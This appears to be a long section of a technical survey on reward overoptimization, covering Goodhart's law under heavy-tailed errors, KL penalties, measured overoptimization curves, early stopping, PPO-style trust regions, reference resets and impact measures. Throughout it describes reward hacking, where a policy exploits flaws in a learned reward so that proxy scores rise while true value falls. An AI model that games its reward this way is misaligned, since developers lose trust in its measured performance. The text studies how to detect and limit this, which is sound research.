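Suppose half of all plans are worth 1 and the other half −1. To pass, a good plan needs an error of at least *t* − 1 and a bad plan needs one of at least *t* + 1. The table compares three error distributions of similar spread: a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution in which the chance of an error above *x* is e^(−*x*), and a power law in which that chance is 1/(1 + *x*)³.

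| Threshold *t* | Average true value, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

A bad plan needs two more points of error than a good one to pass. With normal errors, those points become harder to get as selection gets stronger, so strong selection leaves almost only good plans. With exponential errors, they are equally hard to get however strong the selection is, and the average among passing plans stops changing. With power-law errors, they hardly matter once the error is large. At *t* = 100, a bad plan is 94% as likely to pass as a good one, and the average is almost back to its value before selection.

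If selection keeps the top half of plans, the average true value is 0.68 with normal errors, 0.76 with exponential errors and 0.93 with power-law errors. Someone who compared the three proxies under such mild selection would choose the one with power-law errors, which fails under stronger selection.

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas proved the general result in a 2023 post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. It assumes that V and X are independent and that:

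- V has a finite average;
- X is *subexponential*, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level;
- for some power *p* > 1, the ratio *t*ᵖ · P(V > *t*)/P(X > *t*) tends to zero, so extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors.

Then, as the threshold *t* rises without limit,

E[V | V + X ≥ *t*] → E[V].

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges, using a boundary *h*(*t*) that grows slowly with the threshold *t*, and shows that only the range from −*h* to *h* matters in the limit. Plans with V below −*h* are rare and need an even larger error to pass. Between −*h* and *h*, where nearly all plans lie, the tail of X is so flat that every plan has almost the same chance of passing, and V therefore keeps its original distribution. Between *h* and *t* − *h*, a plan passes only if V and X are both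 fairly large, which is much less likely than one enormous error. Above *t* − *h*, V would have to be enormous, which the third condition makes even rarer.

The same post proves a converse. If P(X > *t* + 1)/P(X > *t*) tends to zero and V has a finite average but no upper limit, stronger selection raises the expected true value without limit. Normal errors meet the condition on the ratio, but exponential errors do not because their ratio stays at 1/e, or about 0.37.

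If error is independent of true value, selection cannot push the average true value below its starting point, because for any given error, the condition V + X ≥ *t* removes only the lowest true values. The theorem can therefore explain optimization that achieves nothing in the end, but not a fall to −216. The companion post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, doubts that independence holds in practice, because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. It also warns that training a model differs from sampling plans and keeping those above a threshold.

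### Useless and harmful optimization

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) classify these outcomes by the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring fraction of plans. They call the effect *weak* if the correlation falls to zero as the fraction shrinks, so that more optimization is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that more optimization does harm. In their example of a plateau, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are exponential, and the behavior is like that in the exponential column above. The power-law column shows the strong effect.

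The correlation between proxy and true value among the plans that score highest on the proxy is an imperfect guide to whether further optimization helps. When true value and error are both normally distributed, this correlation tends to zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter, while the average true value of the selected plans keeps rising.

For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection. If the correlation over all plans is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. Under this rule, selecting the top half requires a correlation of about 0.9, the top 14% requires 0.99, and the top 1% requires 0.99995. The rule also depends on the error distribution. For the thousand plans, where the correlation is 0.87, it would limit selection to the top 57%, whereas a quantilizer does best with the top 10%.

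If the error can depend on the true value, the result can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a thicker tail where the true value is very negative. The highest scores then come increasingly from these cases, and the expected true value falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds two milder outcomes to the classification, a benign effect and no effect, and drops the assumption of independence. It includes a dependent case in which the true value falls to its minimum.

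### Why a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the usual KL penalty may not protect against errors in a learned reward if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Their construction raises the total probability of all outcomes whose error *X* is above a threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. These errors all exceed *t*, so the average error rises by roughly *c* or more. The KL divergence is at most about (*c*/*t*) · log(1/P(X > *t*)). When the error is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so raising *t* can make the divergence as small as desired.

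For the power-law error above, let *c* be 10. With *t* = 1,000, the policy produces the extreme outcomes 1% of the time, which raises the average error by 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. With *t* = 1,000,000, it produces them only 0.001% of the time and raises the average error by the same 15, but at a KL divergence of 0.0003. With normal errors, that divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.024. The KL bound in the second section avoids this problem only because it requires a finite exponential moment. A cap on the density ratio would rule out both policies, since even the first makes the extreme outcomes ten million times as likely as before.

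The result applies to language models because adding a token to a text has a predictable effect and the reward depends only on the finished text. For any distribution of texts, there is therefore a policy that produces it. If true value is light-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being hardly more useful than the starting model.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Under a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing, and true value may still rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL limit. They argue that once the proxy reward is very high, a policy gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme, even if it gives up answer quality to do so, than from exploiting less often. Developers can prevent the failure by bounding the reward, but this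 can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid very large losses.

To find out whether reward models have heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were close to normally distributed, except that the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average reward only about 0.02 higher.

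These results are consistent with light tails, but they concern the reward, not its error. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value, the theory would predict that optimization keeps raising true value. In experiments, true value often falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value, because optimizing for high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike.

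### Measured overoptimization curves

The best-known early curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold reward. With *d* = √KL, the gain over the starting model followed

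best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),
reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β the damage from optimizing too far. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at e² times the KL, or about 7.4 times. The thousand plans are less forgiving, because their gain disappears at only 2.2 times the KL of the peak.

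Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, but a larger language model reached its peak at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on training settings.

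Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach the same reward, so a KL limit that suits one method does not suit the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 are taken as the true objective.

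OpenAI describes a way to estimate the expected true score of best-of-*n* for every *n* up to N from a single set of N outputs with known proxy and true scores. The method ranks the outputs by proxy score from lowest to highest. The output of rank *k* has the highest proxy score in C(*k* − 1, *n* − 1) of the C(N, *n*) possible groups of *n*, where C counts combinations. Multiplying each output's true score by its fraction of the groups and adding the results gives the estimate for that *n*.

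HedgeTune, the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses such paired scores to find where the slope is zero. It can also tune soft best-of-*n*, which draws *n* samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). The choice is nearly random when λ is small and close to ordinary best-of-*n* when λ is large. In one test, the proxy matched the true reward except on the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Once *n* reached about 50, tuning λ gave an expected true reward about 10% higher than best-of-*n* did.

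A second test used trained proxies and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with a larger reward model as the true objective. Tuning recovered the peak where true reward rose and then fell. The best setting was to ignore the proxy where it always conflicted with the true reward. The method needs true scores for calibration, so it is only as good as those scores. It can also settle on a lower peak if the true-reward curve turns more than once.

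### How preference data limits the gain

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the largest recent measurements. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied the number of preference comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, it ran best-of-*n* on 128 new prompts, with *n* up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

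The peak gain grew as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a formula in log M, 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for one in M. The square root of log M fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-*n* with an idealized version of KL-penalized training.

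Their theory explains why more data helps so slowly. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each response relevant with probability *p*. Then no policy with KL divergence K from the base policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. A policy therefore cannot do better than picking the best relevant response among those 2M, and the best of *m* normal draws is only about σ√(2 log *m*) above average. If every response is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by 37%. The KL budget should then grow like log(*p*M), where *p* is the fraction of responses that are relevant, so doubling the data justifies raising the budget by only about 0.69 nats.

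The assumption that one response reveals nothing about another is unrealistic, because reward models learn features that many responses share. The theory also explains why true reward levels off, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given the data, and optimizing that proxy cannot lower true reward on average. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows in a related model that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes.

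### Stopping at the right moment

The experiments above locate the peak by measuring true value. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for cases where true value can't be measured. The analysis covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Each policy corresponds to a point, its occupancy measure, and together these points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return is how far its point lies in that direction.

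Training on a proxy roughly follows the steepest path upwards. In the interior, this path points along the proxy, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the path hits a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose the region is a square in which both coordinates run from −1 to 1, the proxy is *x* + 0.5*y*, and the true reward is *x* − 0.5*y*. The path starts at the centre and reaches the right-hand side at (1, 0.5), where the proxy is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.75. It then follows that side up to the corner (1, 1), which raises the proxy to 1.5 but lowers the true reward to 0.5.

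The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector.

Distance here is between occupancy measures, and the proxy vector includes only directions in which policies can move. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the left-hand side is cos φ times the length of that vector. A true reward at an angle θ from the proxy could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the step, so the step could lower it when φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. In the square, the angle between the rewards is 53.1° and the right-hand side is 0.89. The first part of the path gains 1.12 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.5, so the rule stops when the path reaches the side, where the true reward is 0.75.

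Until the rule stops training, no reward within the angle θ can decrease. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that if the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking along the path, the rule stops at the point on the path with the best worst-case true reward. If that condition fails, the rule may miss the best point, but it still prevents true reward from falling.

To test the rule, they generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, and trained policies on proxies at various angles from the true reward. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. In the square,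 if the proxy were exactly right, stopping at the side would give 1.25 instead of 1.5.

The angle θ is hard to know. If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may stop too late and do as badly as unlimited optimization, while a θ that is too large is safe but gives up more reward than necessary. Someone who can occasionally evaluate the true reward can estimate the angle. The rule also requires occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

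### Where the error sits

In the thousand plans, the same error would be almost harmless in the middle of the ranking. Suppose the proxy is exact for the top plan but gives the plan of rank 500 a score of 50, which is 500 points too high. The average error under the base distribution is still 0.5. Best-of-13 chooses the flawed plan only about three times in a million, so the average true value is 92.9 instead of 86.4, and it keeps rising towards 100 as *n* grows.

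*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies the same question for policy-gradient training, where how fast an output gains probability depends on how far its reward exceeds the current average and how likely the output already is. An error in an output's proxy reward is usually harmless if that reward is below the starting average, because the policy moves away from such outputs anyway, but it can be harmful if the output was the best one.

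Errors on very unlikely outputs also have little effect early in training. This protection weakens with training, because the proof guarantees a negligible effect only for outputs whose initial probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. Best-of-*n* lacks this protection, since it selects an overrated output whenever that output is sampled and scores highest.

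Some errors in the proxy even speed up training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a true reward of 1, a more likely but mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Trained on these true rewards, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and then takes a long time to leave it. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. For the same reason, an overrated bad output can slow training even if its proxy reward is too low to make it the final choice.

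Training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once produced a similar effect. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues adjusted it to ignore mistakes among outputs that score below the language model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both measures with the resulting gains in true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

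## Trust regions in policy optimization

Training changes a policy through many successive updates, and the limits engineers most often impose apply to each update separately. These limits come from numerical optimization, where a *trust region* is the neighbourhood of the current point within which an algorithm relies on a simple model of the function it is maximizing.

### Checking the model against the function

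The classical trust-region method fits a local model, usually a quadratic, to the function at the current point and finds the model's best point within a set radius. It then evaluates the real function there and divides the actual gain by the predicted gain. If this ratio is close to 1, the method takes the step and may enlarge the radius. If the ratio is low, the method shrinks the radius, and if the function fell, it also rejects the step.

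For example, *f*(*x*) = 4*x* − *x*⁴ peaks at *x* = 1 with a value of 3. The method starts at 0 with a radius of 2. It divides the radius by four when the ratio is below 0.25 and doubles it when a full-length step has a ratio above 0.75.

| Trial | From | Radius | Proposed point | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | −8 | −1 | Reject, radius 0.5 |
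| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.94 | 0.969 | Accept, radius 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | Reject, radius 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.955 | Accept, radius 0.5 |

At *x* = 0 the function has a slope of 4 and no curvature, so the model is a straight line that predicts a gain of 8 from a step of 2. This prediction is wrong, but the method can detect the error only by computing *f*(2), not from the slope and curvature at 0.

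The test detects errors in the model of *f*, but not differences between *f* and the true objective when *f* is itself a proxy. A later section extends a region of validity by applying the same test to measurements of the true objective.

### Bounds for policies

In reinforcement learning, evaluating the real function means running the new policy, which takes time and may be risky. Researchers therefore looked for bounds they could compute from data collected with the old policy.

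Here S(π) is a policy's total discounted proxy reward. The *advantage* A(*s*, *a*) is how much more of it the agent gets by taking action *a* in state *s* and then following π than by following π throughout. The gain from switching to a new policy π′ is exactly

S(π′) − S(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(*s*, *a*)],

where the states come from the occupancy measure of π′ and the actions from π′. Nobody knows which states π′ will visit before running it. The usual *surrogate*, L(π′), therefore adds to S(π) the same average computed over the states that the old policy visits.

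Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed how far to trust such an estimate. If an agent acts greedily on estimated state values that are off by at most some amount, its return can fall by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times that amount, or 198 times for γ = 0.99. Their *conservative policy iteration* instead mixes a small share α of the greedy policy into the old one, and guarantees

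S(π_new) − S(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [Ā − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

Here Ā is the greedy policy's average advantage over the states the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of the greedy policy's average advantage in any one state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α². If returns run from 0 to 1, Ā is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the recommended α is 1/4,000 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

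Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any new policy by replacing α with the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. The penalty is still quadratic because the surrogate goes wrong only where an earlier difference in behaviour has changed the state and the policies also act differently there. Since the square of total variation is at most the KL divergence, it follows that

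S(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · max over *s* of KL(π‖π′), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. This KL averages over the old policy's actions, but *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds in the other direction. At π′ = π the right-hand side equals the current return, so a policy that maximizes it cannot have a lower return than the current one.

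The second section's example of an agent that can slip into a bad state shows how conservative the bound is. Suppose the agent starts in the good state and the proxy gives a reward of 1 per step in the bad state and 0 in the good one, so with γ = 0.99 the return is at most 100. Raising the slip probability from 1% to 2% raises the surrogate by 25.0 and the actual proxy return by 16.7. The total-variation form of the bound guarantees only that the return will fall by no more than 170, and the KL form only that it will fall by no more than 6,060.

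Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, maximizes the surrogate while keeping the average KL over visited states below a chosen limit δ. This gives up the strict guarantee of improvement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that such a step can reduce return by at most an amount that depends on δ. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) restored the classical ratio test and an adjustable radius.

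### What the bounds leave out

These bounds are stated entirely in terms of proxy reward, and they limit the error in estimating the proxy return after a policy change. Schulman and colleagues call S the "true objective" because they take the reward as given and ask only whether the surrogate predicts S. Limiting the gap between proxy return and true value requires an assumption about the proxy's errors, as in the bounds of the second section.

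Suppose the true reward in the slip example is 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and each update maximizes the total-variation form of the bound. The first update raises the slip probability from 1% to 1.064%. The surrogate predicts a proxy gain of 1.60, the bound guarantees 0.80, and the actual gain is 1.55. The bound also guarantees a positive gain for every later update.

| Updates | Slip probability | Proxy return | True return |
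|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| 19 | 2% | 66.4 | 33.6 |
| About 430 | 10% | 90.8 | 9.2 |

The proxy return rises at every update and the true return falls by the same amount. The first update would also pass the ratio test, since the actual proxy gain is 97% of the predicted gain. Smaller steps would only slow the decline.

### Clipping and its successors

Most language-model training uses a simpler rule from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman introduced with other colleagues in 2017. Let *w* be the density ratio of a sampled action under the new policy relative to the policy that generated the sample. PPO maximizes the average of

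min(*w*·A, clip(*w*, 1 − *c*, 1 + *c*)·A),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, and *c* is often 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability earns nothing more once *w* exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability earns nothing more once *w* is below 0.8.

Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability ratio outside the clipping range, but the ratio can still leave that range because an update for one action also changes the probabilities of others. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that clipping strictly bounds neither the ratio nor the divergence, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that a policy can move arbitrarily far beyond the clipping range. A quantilizer's cap, by contrast, holds for every action and is defined relative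 to a fixed base distribution.

The sampled ratio is also a poor measure of how much a language model has changed. The total variation between two policies in a given state is half the average of |*w* − 1| under the old policy, so clipping in effect estimates it from a single token. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808 and PPO does not clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved.

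DPPO blocks an update only if it moves the policy further from the one that generated the data and an estimate of the divergence between them already exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability, which takes almost no computation.

In a test of stability, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should reach 100%. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to 100%. The collapse was caused by a small group of updates that sharply lowered the probability of a token in a poorly scored answer. Blocking the updates that lowered such a probability by 0.5 or more prevented the collapse, though these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. Blocking only those that lowered it by 0.8 or more did not prevent the collapse.

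The choice of centre for the trust region also affected stability. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that training was stable when they measured divergence from the probabilities that had generated the samples, and collapsed when they used recomputed ones.

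They also derived a bound for responses of at most T tokens without discounting. Its penalty is 2ξT(T − 1) times the squared total variation at the worst token position, where ξ is the largest absolute reward. For 1,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, a total variation of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 2, the largest possible change in return. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound.

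Other papers from 2026 refine the rule further. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues against using the same threshold at every position in the text. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* replaces the block with a smooth penalty. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* observes that DPPO and similar methods still use the sampled ratio to decide whether an update moves away from the old policy, and proposes a test consistent with the divergence.

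These methods control each step better, which can make a proxy easier to optimize. When Qi and colleagues trained against a learned reward model, DPPO raised the reward score faster and further than a version of PPO did. That increase alone could mean more overoptimization. However, the trained model also won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares answers, so at least some of the gain carried over to a different judge.

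### A moving centre and a fixed one

TRPO and PPO centre each trust region on the latest policy, so they limit how far the policy moves in each update but not how far it moves in total. A penalty on divergence from a fixed base policy limits the total movement. Language-model training often uses both. For example, NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combined a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.4 with a small KL penalty towards a reference model.

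The thousand plans show the difference. Suppose each update maximizes the average proxy score minus 50 times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best response multiplies each plan's probability under the reference by exp(score/50) and rescales. If the reference is always the base distribution, the policy stops there, with a true value of 64.5. If the reference is always the latest policy, the factors accumulate:

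| Updates | KL from the base distribution | Average proxy score | Chance of the flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.05 | 0.1% | 49.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 65.7 | 0.2% | 64.5 |
| 7 | 1.64 | 92.9 | 1.4% | 86.0 |
| 50 | 3.60 | 99.0 | 9.5% | 51.5 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 99.8 | 33% | −65 |
| 500 | 5.87 | 99.9 | 63% | −216 |

Each update stays within a KL of 0.15 from the policy before it, and the updates keep getting smaller. Since this is a single choice with no later states, the surrogate is exact and every update is certain to improve the proxy. But the true value falls at every update after the seventh.

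Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general rule that if training converges between resets, *k* rounds with a penalty of strength β lead to the same policy as one round with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/*k*. In the example, seven updates are equivalent to a fixed reference with a penalty of about 7.1, and 500 updates to one with a penalty of 0.1. Resetting the reference therefore gradually weakens the penalty.

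A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy can help a lot when the proxy is easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with another small language model scoring its answers. Accuracy on test problems fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. They made only one update per batch of samples, so every probability ratio was 1 at the time of the update and clipping would have had no effect.

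### Evidence on updating the reference

Several experiments suggest that resetting sometimes has an advantage over choosing a weaker penalty from the start, which would not be the case if resetting only weakened the penalty.

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski et al. (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). They updated the reference model during training, either by copying the current model into it at fixed intervals or by blending in a share of the current model at every step. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, copying raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%, and blending raised it to 27.3%. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, training with an updated reference gave better answers, and their quality peaked at a larger KL. Results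 on smaller tasks were less consistent. On a summarization task, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with blending lost to ordinary DPO in 47.8% of comparisons and won 40.0%. GPT-4 judged the answers, so these results measure agreement with another proxy.

*Scaling Up RL* used resets to prolong training on mathematics, code and puzzles that programs could check. As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the objective and updates shrank. When validation scores fell or levelled off, the researchers replaced the reference model with a copy of the current model and restarted the optimizer. They changed nothing else at the first reset, and scores began to improve again. Later resets coincided with new data, changed rewards or more samples per problem, so the final gains, such as 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, cannot be attributed to resetting alone.

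Ackermann and colleagues' experiments are closer to a controlled comparison. The table gives win rates against reference answers, with penalty strengths tuned separately for each method. A larger reward model served as the true objective for summarization, and GPT-4.1 nano judged responses to the general instructions.

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
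| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets raised the win rate by about 16 percentage points in two of the seven cases and by about 8 in a third. They changed it by half a point in three others and lowered it by 3.6 points for the largest instruction model. Resets changed DPO's results on summarization by less than two percentage points in either direction, a much smaller effect than Gorbatovski and colleagues found on AlpacaEval 2.

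For Pythia 1B, neither a weaker fixed penalty nor one that weakened on the same schedule matched the resets, so the path of training matters as well as its end point. Ackermann and colleagues observed that when training continued after the proxy reward had levelled off, the policy moved to a flatter region, where small changes to its weights altered the reward less. The reward model also scored the policy's outputs more accurately there, and the next round could start from that policy.

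*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a moving reference. After each policy update, the reference's weights become an average of their old values, weighted by η, and the current policy's weights, weighted by 1 − η. Combined with a new KL estimator, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering test with web search, from 29.7% to 45.8%. These figures do not measure the moving reference's contribution separately from the estimator's.

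In Zhang and Ba's analysis, the distance between policy and reference stabilizes if κ is below 1 + η, where κ is the learning rate times the penalty strength times the local curvature of the KL. Even then, their equations imply that under a constant reward gradient the policy keeps moving at a fraction (1 − η)/(1 − η + κ) of its unpenalized speed. If η is 0.9 and κ is 0.1, it moves at half speed indefinitely. It stops only if η is 1, meaning the reference is fixed.

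If flatness explains why resets help, training can promote it directly. Ackermann and colleagues did this by penalizing the size of the reward gradient, with no KL penalty. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate rose to 59.2%, and accuracy in the school-mathematics experiment rose to 67.8%, both higher than with a fixed reference. Their theoretical argument relies on the assumption that similar answers have similar true rewards, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. A proxy that overrates a broad range of similar answers by the same amount has no such peak, and the gradient penalty could even steer training towards those answers.

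## Impact measures: limiting how much the agent changes

Divergence penalties and trust regions keep an agent's behaviour close to that of another policy. An impact measure instead penalizes the agent for how much it changes the world, or the options available to it or to people. This approach assumes that a proxy usually describes the task well enough but leaves out other things people care about. For example, a robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room gets no reward for avoiding a vase in its path. If the robot leaves everything but the box roughly as it was, this omission does no harm.

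*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that a penalty on large changes might work because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so the penalty is a rough substitute for the missing part of the reward. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as getting an agent to do its task and "do nothing else", and warns that this is hard to formalize.

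### Baseline, deviation and weight

Most proposals give the agent this reward at each step:

proxy reward − λ · *d*(current state, baseline state).

The *baseline* is the state used for comparison, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* *d* is the distance between the actual state and the baseline. The *weight* λ sets how much proxy reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation.

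Suppose the total proxy reward cannot exceed B, and doing nothing earns zero with no penalty. The best plan then has a total deviation of at most B/λ, because any plan with more would score below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. This bound on measured impact holds however strong the optimizer is, but it limits the loss of true value only if *d* is large for every harmful change.

### Low-impact AI

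In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed an AI that maximizes *u* − λR, where *u* is a bounded score for the task and R measures the AI's impact. The baseline for impact is a world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world possible, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through.

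Any action moves atoms and eventually changes the weather, so the exact state of the world always differs from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare the probabilities of broad features. They would list billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange, and set

R = max over *v* of |P(*v* | X) − P(*v* | not X)|,

where *v* is a combination of values for all the features. If the breakfast that the AI makes for one capricious voter happens to swing an election, R hardly changes, because nobody could have predicted the effect.

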